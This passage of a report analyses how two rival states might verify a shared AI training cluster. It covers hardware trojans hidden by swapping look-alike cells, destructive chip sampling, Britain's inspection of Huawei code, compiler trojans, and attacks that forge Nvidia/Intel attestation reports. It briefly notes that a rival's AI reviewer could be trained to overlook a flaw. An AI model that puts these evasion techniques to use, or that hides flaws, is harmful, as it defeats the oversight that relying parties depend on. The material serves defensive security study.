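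To demonstrate this, they put a backdoor into complete layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor core that uses the RISC-V instruction set. The core checks whether a program has permission for each action it attempts, such as reading protected memory. Three swaps between XNOR and XOR cells in the 65 nm layout, or two between inverters and buffers in the 28 nm layout, made the core always grant permission. The new cells connected to the existing wires in the same places, so nothing else had to move.

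Any program could then have read secret keys or bypassed the checks on the firmware. The researchers verified the designs in simulation but never manufactured them. They could still judge what an inspector would see, because Puschner's images already contained nearly all the cells. This backdoor has no trigger, so it would become apparent as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A stealthier version would need many more swaps.

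Dorschel and colleagues also built a better detector. The old method flagged any cell that matched its reference image poorly, which dirt or noise can cause. The new one flags a cell only if another cell type's reference image matches clearly better. It found all 24 of Puschner's replacements, including the three the blue team had missed. In that part of the test, it reduced false alarms from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misclassified bright blemishes as vias.

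The perfect score is consistent with the finding about look-alikes because the red team's random swaps happened to involve cells that a careful comparison could tell apart. The new detector can only guess when two cells have identical vias.

In the proposed defence, designers tell their software not to use the look-alike cells. For the 28 nm library, this meant excluding nine cell types, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert the forbidden cells, but those cells would no longer resemble any that belonged in the design. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to make sure that no two cell types in future libraries share a via pattern.

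In the example run, however, only the American designer could take this precaution, and only before manufacture. Chinese inspectors could request it for the next generation of chips but could not add it to 20,000 finished accelerators.

Dorschel and colleagues assume an attacker who can only swap in cells from the foundry's own library. This is realistic for one employee or hacker with access to the files, because the normal production process would then manufacture the altered chip. They consider it impossible in practice to defend against a malicious foundry with no such restriction. They studied only images, so electrical tests might catch some of the swaps. Imaging that reveals dopants might also distinguish some of the cells that look alike, but they expect good dopant images of an entire chip to be costly and hard to obtain. They also predict that cells will become even more alike below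 28 nm. This prediction is plausible but rests on only four cell libraries.

### From a test chip to an accelerator

Nvidia's H100 accelerator, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres. TSMC makes it with its 4N process, several generations beyond 28 nm. The later Blackwell accelerators have 208 billion transistors on two dies. The Puschner chip with the most cells had about 1.5 million. If a cell contains ten transistors on average, the H100 has more than 5,000 times as many transistors as that chip.

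The examined part of the 28 nm chip covered just under one square millimetre and took 36 hours to photograph. At the same speed, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph an H100. The H100's smaller features need finer images, which would take longer. But a state could run many microscopes at once, and Ruhr University Bochum notes that manufacturers already sell electron microscopes designed for photographing chips. The time required probably would not by itself stop a government from inspecting a few accelerators.

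False alarms may be the bigger problem. If an accelerator has a billion cells, the improved detector's false-alarm rate on the 28 nm chip would give inspectors about 62,000 suspicious cells to examine, assuming that images of a much denser chip would be as good. The supplying party could blame dust for all of them. Inspectors could compare the same location on several chips, since dust is unlikely to land in the same place twice, but that would multiply the microscope time and the number of accelerators destroyed.

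An accelerator also depends on its memory stacks and on other chips on its circuit board. Inspecting the processor die does not reveal whether these parts contain hidden circuits.

### Imaging without destroying the chip

All this imaging destroys the chip, so an accelerator that passes inspection cannot then be used for training. A method that left the chip intact could in principle check every accelerator before it entered the cluster.

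X-ray tomography combines many X-ray images of a finished chip into a three-dimensional picture. According to Dorschel and colleagues, however, doing this in enough detail to inspect a circuit has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Few countries have one, and scanning 20,000 AI accelerators there is hardly realistic. Infrared light also passes through silicon, so it can be used to image a chip from the back. Its wavelength is around a micrometre, roughly 40 times 28 nm, so the images can show the arrangement of larger blocks but not the details of a cell.

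*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that ordinary X-ray and CT scans can reveal some physical irregularities and packaging problems. Such scans could help expose a crude counterfeit. Laboratories usually reserve the more conclusive methods for small samples, high-risk batches or parts that already look suspicious, because those methods need expensive equipment and skilled analysts.

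Electrical tests are cheap enough to run on every chip, but a chip whose trojan waits for a rare trigger gives correct outputs until that trigger occurs. Inspectors can also compare a chip's power use with that of a chip known to be clean. Becker and colleagues ask where inspectors would get the clean chip, which is a problem in the example run because every available accelerator comes from the supplying party.

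### How many chips to destroy

The relying party would therefore have to destroy a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose it destroys a share *p* of the accelerators, and *n* of them contain a trojan. Each altered chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that at least one ends up under the microscope is then approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest sampling one in 1,000 of the tamper-resistant devices they propose. They use this formula in a footnote but mislabel the result as the chance that no altered chip is sampled. For the example cluster, sampling one in 1,000 means destroying 20 accelerators. If 1,000 of the 20,000 contained a trojan, the sample would include at least one 63% of the time. If only 20 did, the chance would be about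 2%.

A 2% chance of getting caught will not deter many governments. Under the rule for covert adversaries, the loss from getting caught would have to be more than 50 times the expected gain. The relying party would have to destroy about 4,100 accelerators, a fifth of the cluster, to have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 altered chips.

Aarne and Petrie estimate that a saboteur would need many compromised chips to evade rules on AI training, but might need only one to extract a powerful model. Sampling can easily miss a single chip, so it is a poor protection against theft of the model's weights.

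The chance of finding a trojan by testing a sample of chips also depends on where the trojan entered. Because the foundry prints every chip from the same masks, a trojan in the layout or the masks normally appears in the whole batch. *TPAD* (2015), which proposes its own methods for preventing and detecting trojans, calls destructive tests ideal for such trojans, since a few chips are enough. Sampling works much less well if someone edits or swaps 20 chips after manufacture, or if a government pays for a second set of masks and mixes a small altered batch into the delivery.

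The relying party should choose its sample after the accelerators arrive, so that the supplying party cannot set aside clean ones for inspection. The relying party would then have to guard the rest. Spare parts should be sampled and guarded in the same way, because a 60-day run will need replacements, and a saboteur could save the altered chips for those.

All these percentages assume that inspectors recognise the trojan when they examine an altered chip under the microscope. If the trojan consists of swaps between cells that look identical, it is invisible in every chip, so the chance of finding it is close to zero even if the relying party destroys the whole cluster to inspect it.

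### When the designer is the suspect

Puschner, Dorschel and their colleagues assume that the original design is trustworthy and that someone alters it later, for instance at the foundry. This fits the American position fairly well, because an American firm has its own layout and could use these methods to check the chips TSMC made from it.

China, by contrast, suspects the designer. If the designer put a trojan into the official layout, the chip will match the layout. Warnecke and colleagues built an accelerator trojan that made the circuit 0.24% larger. It would probably stand out if a foundry had added it, but if Nvidia had put it in the layout, it would look like any other part of the chip.

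Chinese inspectors would therefore have to work out what the circuit does, not just whether it matches a file. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces the methods for recovering a chip's logic, from manual analysis to graph theory and machine learning, and lists several problems that nobody has yet addressed. Even with a complete reconstruction, the inspectors would still have to judge whether each unexplained circuit was a trojan, a debugging aid or a leftover from an earlier product.

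The supplying party fears this kind of inspection. If the American side refused to hand over the layout, the inspectors could still compare the accelerators with one another. That could expose a small altered batch, but not a trojan present in every chip.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* proposes combining several layers of protection because no single technique is sufficient. It proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data without disclosing trade secrets. In the example, a neutral laboratory could receive the layout from Nvidia, take apart accelerators that China chose, and report only whether they matched the layout. Both governments would have to trust the laboratory, and China would still have to trust the layout.

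The same paper recommends matching the level of assurance to how critical a chip is. For a joint run, this favours Cankaya's idea of leaving the accelerators untrusted and having very small devices do the critical checks. The two sides could have such a device made at 90 nm and keep look-alike cells out of its design. Puschner's team photographed about two square millimetres of a 90 nm chip in 34 hours, analysed the images in two more hours, and found every change.

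## Britain's inspection of Huawei's code

Source code is easier to inspect than silicon because reading it destroys nothing, and inspectors can return to the same file when they have a new suspicion. In 2010, Britain began inspecting the code of China's Huawei, which supplied telephone and broadband equipment, and for several years it published frank reports on the results. The roles match those in the running example, but the nationalities differ. Here the supplier was Chinese, and Britain both relied on the equipment and was the host.

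### A laboratory inside the supplier

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre and Huawei paid for it, as Capacity Media's *Huawei claims 'largest global cyber security centre' in bid to reassure industry* notes, so the inspectors were checking their own employer's products. In June 2013 a parliamentary committee raised concerns about the centre and asked for an urgent review. In his statement *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that officials had completed the review. An oversight board followed in early 2014.

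The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* describes the centre's safeguards. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. The head of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and the network operators BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could overrule the other members. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year, at the government's expense, and found no major concerns.

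The inspectors had Huawei's source code, its equipment, and replicas of the operators' networks to test it in. NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. With just under 40 staff, the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019.

### Several hundred flaws and no sign of sabotage

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board advised that any risks to national security from Huawei's involvement had been sufficiently mitigated. From 2018 it gave only "limited assurance" because of Huawei's bad engineering.

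The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* gives the most detail. Inspectors compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, a common library for encrypting network traffic. The complete copies came from four versions of the library. An engineer fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find and repair every affected copy. Huawei cut the complete copies to six in the newer software, but that software still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating to 2006.

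The inspectors also counted calls to functions that copy or format data in memory. Huawei's own rules banned the unsafe variants, which do not check whether the data fits, so an attacker can send too much and overwrite adjacent memory. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about one in eight direct calls to these functions still used an unsafe variant. Some code called a function with "safe" in its name, but a line elsewhere redefined that name to mean the unsafe one. The oversight board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

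Inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators in 2018 alone. NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. That conclusion is reasonable given so much ordinary carelessness, but the number of defects also shows the limits of code review. A saboteur who wanted a way into the network could have left out one more length check, and inspectors could not have distinguished that omission from the accidental ones.

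Another serious weakness was an outside supplier's old operating system, which was due to lose mainstream support in 2020. All the programs running on it shared one memory space, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. Replacing it often meant sending someone to change a circuit board. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, they dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life.

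### Was it the same code?

Inspectors who have read the source code still need to know that it produced the binary, the compiled file of machine instructions that the equipment runs.

They cannot simply compile the source and compare the two files. Ordinary builds often insert the date or the name of a folder, or process files in whatever order the computer happens to list them, so the same source can produce a different binary each time. A reproducible build removes these differences:

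1. The supplier hands over all the source code and a precise recipe, including the version of every tool and library and every setting.
2. Engineers fix whatever would vary, for example by using an agreed date and sorting the files.
3. The supplier builds the binary and commits to its hash.
4. The inspectors follow the recipe on their own clean computer and compare hashes.
5. They check that the equipment carries the same binary.

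If the supplier signs its software, the inspectors cannot recreate the signature without the secret key, so they compare everything except the signature.

The British centre accepted a looser standard, "binary equivalence", under which two files could differ if someone could explain the differences. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* recounts that the first attempt to meet it, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters was sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei appears to have sent the full code only from 2017. That year Huawei and the centre achieved a repeatable build for one of four pilot products, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions not in use in Britain.

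The inspectors then looked at how Huawei built its software. They found many files left on the computers from earlier builds, and outdated compilers that could produce different output from the same source code. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings.

By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei was doing the work as a special project for Britain and not as part of its normal process. Each verification also covered only one version of one product, and four British operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them.

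### Huawei's reply and the end of the board

Huawei's public replies were conciliatory. It welcomed the 2018 report, according to ITPro's *UK gov*, and promised to improve its engineering. It later pledged $2 billion over five years to transform its software development, though NCSC said it had seen no credible plan for the money. After the 2020 report, it asked that all vendors face an equally robust test, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The request was fair because, without comparable reports on Ericsson or Nokia, the public could not tell how much worse Huawei's code was than its competitors'.

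The United States disrupted this arrangement in May 2020, when it extended its sanctions to chips that Huawei had designed and other firms made with American technology. NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other firms' processors or rebuild its supply chain with "unknown and untested tools", and that gaining confidence in the resulting equipment might be impossible. The sanctions also threatened to stop Huawei sending products to its own inspection centre, so the centre moved into a separate company in November 2020.

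In July 2020 the government announced that Huawei equipment would have to be removed from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. It made this a legal duty for 35 operators in October 2022, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Its *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* cites the poor engineering and the risk that China could compel Huawei to hide malicious functions in its equipment. Huawei equipment that remains in use must still go through the centre or an approved alternative, as must software updates other than emergency patches.

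The public part of the arrangement has ended. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* found that no annual report had appeared since 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported in June 2024 that the government had replaced the board with internal oversight. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported that operators were still removing Huawei equipment in January 2026.

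### When both sides use the same bad compiler

A compromised compiler raises a worry similar to NCSC's about untested tools. Inspectors could read every line of source code, build it themselves and get a binary whose hash matches the supplier's. If both sides used the same compromised compiler, both binaries would still contain the same backdoor.

This is the compiler trojan that Ken Thompson described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He first changed a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a secret password while compiling it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one. When the compiler recognised its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new copy. He could then compile the altered compiler once and restore the clean source. Compiling that clean source with the infected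 binary produced another infected binary.

David A. Wheeler published an answer in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. Call the suspect compiler's binary *A* and its source code *S*. The inspectors also need an independent compiler, *T*, and they compile twice:

*X* = *S* compiled with *T*

*Y* = *X* used to compile *S* again

*X* and *A* will contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if *A*, like *X*, is a faithful translation of *S*, the two should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling *S* with *A* produces *A*, so compiling *S* with *X* should produce a *Y* that matches *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's traps, *T* will not have copied them into *X*, and *Y* will differ from *A*.

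*T* can contain backdoors, as long as none affects *S* in the same way. This makes the method suitable for rivals, because China could choose a compiler that no American firm had touched and run it on Chinese computers. Wheeler demonstrated the technique on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. A match shows only that *A* corresponds to *S*, so someone still has to check *S* itself for backdoors. The compiler must also give the same output every time, and some of Huawei's compilers did not.

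### What is open on an accelerator

In the example run, the Chinese inspectors could not use Wheeler's method on the compiler that matters most, which is Nvidia's final compilation step and produces the instructions its chips execute. That step is closed, so the inspectors would not have *S*. The main CUDA driver library and cuBLAS, the matrix library that the *GPUBreach* attackers altered, are also closed.

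Other parts are open source. In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the server's operating system, and its Blackwell accelerators require this open version. NCCL, the library accelerators use to exchange partial results, and the PyTorch framework are also open. But the kernel modules pass much of the work to firmware on a small processor inside the accelerator. Nvidia supplies this firmware as a signed binary of tens of megabytes, without source code. The inspectors could read and rebuild the modules and still not know what the accelerator does with the requests the modules send it.

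Huawei has also opened some of the software for its Ascend accelerators. Its MindSpore framework has been open source since 2020. In September 2025 it promised to open most of its CANN toolkit by the end of that year, but for the compiler and the virtual instruction set it promised only open interfaces. It supplies the firmware as binaries. If China were the supplier, American inspectors would face much the same gap in the available source code.

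Today the relying party could build the framework, the communication library and the kernel modules from source code it had read, and record the hashes of everything else. It could also examine the compiled programs. A training run uses a limited set of these repeatedly, so the parties could freeze that set before the run starts, and each side could translate the machine instructions back into readable form. This would reveal a hidden branch added by a compiler, but not an instruction that firmware changed after loading, as *GPUBreach* did in the card's memory.

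To go further, the relying party would need something like the Banbury centre, with the source code of the firmware and the closed libraries. Its job would be easier than Britain's in one way, because the cluster has a single model of accelerator and the parties could keep one version of the software for all 60 days. Nvidia might resist because of what the inspectors would learn. The British centre normally reported flaws to NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 it found one of national significance and delayed giving Huawei the full details while Britain assessed and reduced the risk. Chinese inspectors who did the same with Nvidia's firmware would have a secret way into American data centres. The two governments would have to agree beforehand who learns of a flaw and when.

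### Cheaper inspection with AI

AI has made reading code much cheaper. In August 2025, the finalists' automated systems in a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of 70 planted flaws and 18 that nobody had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A centre with 40 staff could use such tools to search far more code than the Banbury inspectors could. AI can also help reconstruct what a closed binary does, which should make secret firmware easier to inspect.

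Removing accidental flaws would make deliberate ones harder to hide. But a search that finds no flaws does not prove there are none. Each side would also want to use its own AI, since a model supplied by the other could have been trained to overlook a particular flaw.

Formal verification can give a stronger result. Engineers state a property precisely, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and prove mathematically that the code has it for every possible input. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years in the 2000s. AI can now do much of this work. Those relying on the code do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, human or machine, because they can check the proof with a small program of their own.

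Nvidia already writes some security-critical firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs, so it could hand over proofs along with the source. The parties would still have to agree on which properties to prove, because firmware that never writes outside its own memory could copy the model's weights to a place where it is allowed to write.

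## Nvidia's confidential computing and the attacks on it

Inspectors who have read and rebuilt a piece of firmware still need to know whether the accelerator is running it. They can't look inside a working chip, so they need a report from it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can produce a signed list of hashes that identifies their firmware and settings, and a user can check this list remotely. This procedure, called remote attestation, is part of confidential computing, a set of features intended to stop a machine's operator from reading or altering a customer's work.

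Nvidia built these features for customers such as a hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company. The hospital trusts Nvidia but does not fully trust the cloud company. In the example run, the third country hosting the cluster takes the place of the cloud company. China, the relying party, trusts neither the host nor Nvidia.

### The protected machine around the GPU

The server's main processor (CPU) loads the GPU's program and feeds it data, so Nvidia's protection needs a CPU with a similar feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Such a CPU can create a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the server's operating system never receives. The server's administrators can start and stop this virtual machine but should see only encrypted data inside it. The CPU also signs a report on the software the virtual machine loaded, using a key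 that traces back to Intel or AMD.

The GPU cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the weights sit unencrypted in its high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia relies on the packaging to protect them. The memory and the processor share one dense package, and opening it to probe the wiring would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia treats PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU, as untrusted.

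### From power-on to the first calculation

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how a protected GPU starts. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in much of the rest. They combined Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts with traffic that they intercepted on a server with H100 accelerators. By their account, the main steps are these:

1. The factory burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip, and Nvidia signs a certificate for it.
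2. When the server powers on, an external root of trust checks the signature on the GPU's first firmware. This is a separate security chip made by Microchip, which some systems lack. The GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks the same firmware again, using code fixed permanently in the silicon.
3. The driver hands over the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. The FSP verifies Nvidia's signature on a small first part, and that part verifies and loads the remainder.
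4. The GSP starts SEC2, a small processor designed for confidential computing. SEC2 sets aside most of the GPU's memory as a protected region. A firewall cuts the host off from this region and from most of the GPU's control registers.
5. The driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GSP. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
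6. The user's checking software requests a report. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create a signing key, so different firmware leads to a different key. It signs 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting.
7. The checking software traces the GPU's certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate. It asks one Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them and downloads the expected hashes from another. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and the driver starts to accept work.

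From then on, the virtual machine encrypts data before putting it in a shared area of memory, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it inside the protected region. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each message carries a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends also count the messages, so the host cannot record a valid one and resend it later.

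In a joint run, the two governments could use these reports to control access to the model. They could split the key to the encrypted checkpoints, and each could release its half only to machines whose reports showed they were running the agreed software. This would work only if the reports were true.

### What the researchers could not see

Gu and colleagues could read and modify the open part of Nvidia's driver, but the processors inside the GPU run closed firmware, and the researchers could not establish for certain which processor does what. According to an Nvidia talk, the FSP sets up the protected mode and produces the report, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors lie inside the trusted area. That is true for a customer who trusts Nvidia, but Chinese inspectors who wanted to examine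 the firmware would need to know which firmware to request.

The team also scanned the address range through which the host can reach the GPU's control registers, about 4.2 million positions. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do, so the team could not tell whether any of these were dangerous.

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in several of the six kinds of path that carry data between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the contents of management commands but leaves their queue information readable, so a hostile host could follow when commands run and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The signals confirming that the GPU has erased its memory are also unprotected. The team reported these weaknesses to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the queue information too.

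The sixth path, used by CUDA, matters most for a training run. It carries the weights, the training data and the programs that run on the GPU. The team could see which keys CUDA requested but not how it used them, because the relevant software is closed. They marked the secrecy and integrity of this path as unknown, and call their account of how it should work "reasoned speculation".

### How large a protected group can be

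The team tested one H100 at a time because their system did not yet support more, a common limitation. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, a confidential virtual machine could use only one Blackwell accelerator. It could use eight of the older Hopper accelerators, but the data passing between them over NVLink was unencrypted.

Nvidia's confidential computing now supports groups of up to eight Blackwell B200 or B300 accelerators, with encryption on the NVLink connections between them. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would extend the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. The example cluster would need 2,500 groups of eight or 278 such racks. Either way, the groups or racks would have to exchange results over an ordinary network, where the training software must encrypt the data itself.

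### What protection costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight B200s. It measures inference (using a finished model to answer requests) separately from training.

| Work | Slowdown with protection |
|---|---|
| Inference, one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
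| Inference, one GPU, adapted software | usually under 1% |
| Inference, four GPUs, adapted software | 1.5% |
| Inference, eight GPUs, adapted software | about 3% |
| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% |
| Training, eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The inference figures for four and eight GPUs are for fairly long answers. With short answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the loss on eight GPUs was about 14%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing low losses, but they also report the bad results. Nvidia likewise advertises up to 98% of the unprotected inference speed.

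Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it slows communication because the hardware has to encrypt data that moves between chips. Sending one instruction to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, though software can avoid most of this delay by bundling instructions. On NVLink, which connects the GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured 10–18% less bandwidth, and a short message between two GPUs took about four times as long. These slowdowns affect every training step. An answer on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, had promised no loss of performance on NVLink.

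An 11–13% slowdown would extend the 60-day example run by about a week, which two governments might well accept. But the slowdown was measured on a single server with models of 41 to 43 billion weights, whereas the example run needs 2,500 servers to work on one model.

Communication between servers is likely to slow down much more. In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads the GPU's memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential computing blocks this, so data has to pass through the CPU at each end. The protected connection between a GPU and its CPU carries only about 10 gigabytes per second, while large clusters commonly give each GPU a network link that can carry 50 gigabytes per second. Any time the run spends waiting for the network could therefore be up to five times as long. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this slowdown.

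A newer standard called TDISP would bring the GPU and the network card into the protected area and remove the detour. The CPU, GPU, network card and all their software have to support it. Gu and colleagues note that the first pieces reached Linux only in February 2026.

### Forged reports for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik disclosed an attack on the CPU's part of this arrangement. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's CPU and its memory and records the traffic. Its second-hand parts cost under $1,000, and a hobbyist could build it with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

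The CPU encrypts this traffic, but it always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted block, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's older protection for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory. The newer design gave up some security to cover a terabyte.

The team recovered the key that an Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports by watching for repetitions. The machine had all its updates, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted. The team could use this key to sign a valid-looking report for a computer with no protection. They also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a new AMD feature meant to hide the encrypted data.

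They then presented the Nvidia report of a GPU in a different computer as their own, and software from Phala Network, a company that offers confidential computing, accepted it. This meant they could run the work unprotected while the user's check of Nvidia's confidential computing still succeeded.

The team did this without breaking the GPU. The GPU's report was genuine, but it showed only that a properly protected GPU existed somewhere. The user relied on the CPU's report to know that this GPU was doing the work, and the team could forge that report. Linking the two reports more tightly would not help much, because someone who can sign anything in the CPU's name can also sign a false link.

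A related attack called WireTap had appeared a month earlier. It worked on computers with the previous generation of memory and took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The worst part for the joint run is that an attacker would not have to touch the cluster. It could buy a suitable Intel server, extract the key in its own laboratory, and use that key to sign reports for an unprotected computer anywhere. If the two governments released their halves of the checkpoint key to any machine with a valid report, the attacker could obtain both. It would also need a copy of the encrypted checkpoint, which the host of the cluster could easily make.

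### What the vendors say about physical attacks

The manufacturers do not regard this as a flaw they have to fix. In a short security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and its Xeon 6 processors, but says physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no mitigation. The server in Asad and Grunseid's benchmark has a Xeon 6, one of the affected Intel processors.

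Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but list protection against basic ones as a goal. Their examples of basic attacks include devices placed on the PCIe connection or on the server's memory. TEE.fail used a device on the server's memory. However, Nvidia depends on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, and neither promises protection against such devices.

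The exclusion makes sense for a large cloud company, which has guards and a reputation to lose, and whose customers mostly worry about hackers and dishonest employees. It makes much less sense when the host is a state that has an intelligence service and may itself be the adversary.

Existing processors will probably stay vulnerable. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption through an update. Some services have since begun to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only CPUs on an approved list.

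A list would suit the joint run, because the cluster has a fixed set of machines. The parties would register all 5,000 CPUs, two in each of the 2,500 servers, and refuse reports from any other. A key from a server bought elsewhere would then be useless. But someone might have copied a key from a listed CPU before registration, or might open a listed server later. The parties would therefore have to guard the servers from the factory onwards, so they would rely on the guards at least as much as on the encryption.

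### The supplier's word about its own product

Even with perfect guards, China would still have to trust Nvidia, because Nvidia's key anchors every GPU report. Nvidia signs the firmware, so it could sign a second version with a backdoor. It also publishes the list of expected hashes and could add the altered version's hash. It could also certify a key that belongs to a program imitating a GPU. China's checking software would accept the result in all three cases. Washington might compel Nvidia to do this even if Nvidia never wanted to, just as Britain feared that Beijing might compel Huawei.

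The CPU does not provide an independent check, because Intel and AMD are American too.

Nor does a genuine report cover the circuits. It contains hashes of firmware and settings, so a hardware trojan would leave it unchanged.

Attestation would be more useful to China if combined with the kind of source-code inspection that Britain carried out on Huawei's products. If Chinese inspectors had read the firmware's source code and reproduced the binary, they could compare the hashes in the report with their own instead of Nvidia's list. They would then have to trust only the fused key, the permanent start-up code and the circuits that measure and sign, which is far less than all of the secret firmware. But Nvidia would have to explain how the GPU calculates each of the 64 records, and even then a dishonest designer could make the chip sign the expected hashes while running something else.

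The checking service also gives the supplying party a possible way to shut down the run, which confidential computing is not meant to prevent. If Nvidia revoked the certificates halfway through, any machine that followed the rules would reject the GPUs the next time it checked them. According to Nvidia's release notes, users can also mark a GPU as ready by hand, so revocation would not physically stop the chips. The parties could avoid the problem by saving Nvidia's certificates and expected hashes at the start and agreeing to use only those copies, but they would then miss a legitimate warning that someone had stolen a key.

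The United States would benefit more from confidential computing than China would. It has good reason to believe Nvidia's reports, and would mainly worry that the host or China might take the weights. Confidential computing makes that harder as long as nobody tampers with the servers. China would get some protection against the host and outside hackers, but none against the United States, which it suspects most. If the cluster used Huawei accelerators with a similar feature, the positions would be reversed.

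In the protected mode, Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters and debugging port because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Chinese engineers inspecting the chip for odd behaviour would lose these tools too. Nvidia offers a development mode that turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

### A second checking service

A user can have Intel, rather than Nvidia, check the report. Intel's service, Intel Trust Authority, can check the reports of an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU together and return a single signed result. This would help if hackers took over Nvidia's own checking service, or if that service approved a report it should have rejected.

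It would not help against Nvidia itself. Any checker needs Nvidia's root certificate to verify the signature. It also needs Nvidia's list of hashes to interpret the contents, unless someone has produced an independent list. If Nvidia certified a false key, Intel's service would accept it as genuine.

China could do better by running the checking software on its own computers. Nvidia publishes the source code of such software, and the comparison is simple. Each government could then do the check itself instead of depending on a foreign company to do it. Both would still be checking statements signed with Nvidia's key, unless both sides held the root of trust.

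### Recognising a chip by its behaviour

Some researchers have tried to identify a GPU by its physical behaviour instead of relying on the vendor's key. Manufacturing always leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and a program can measure their effects.

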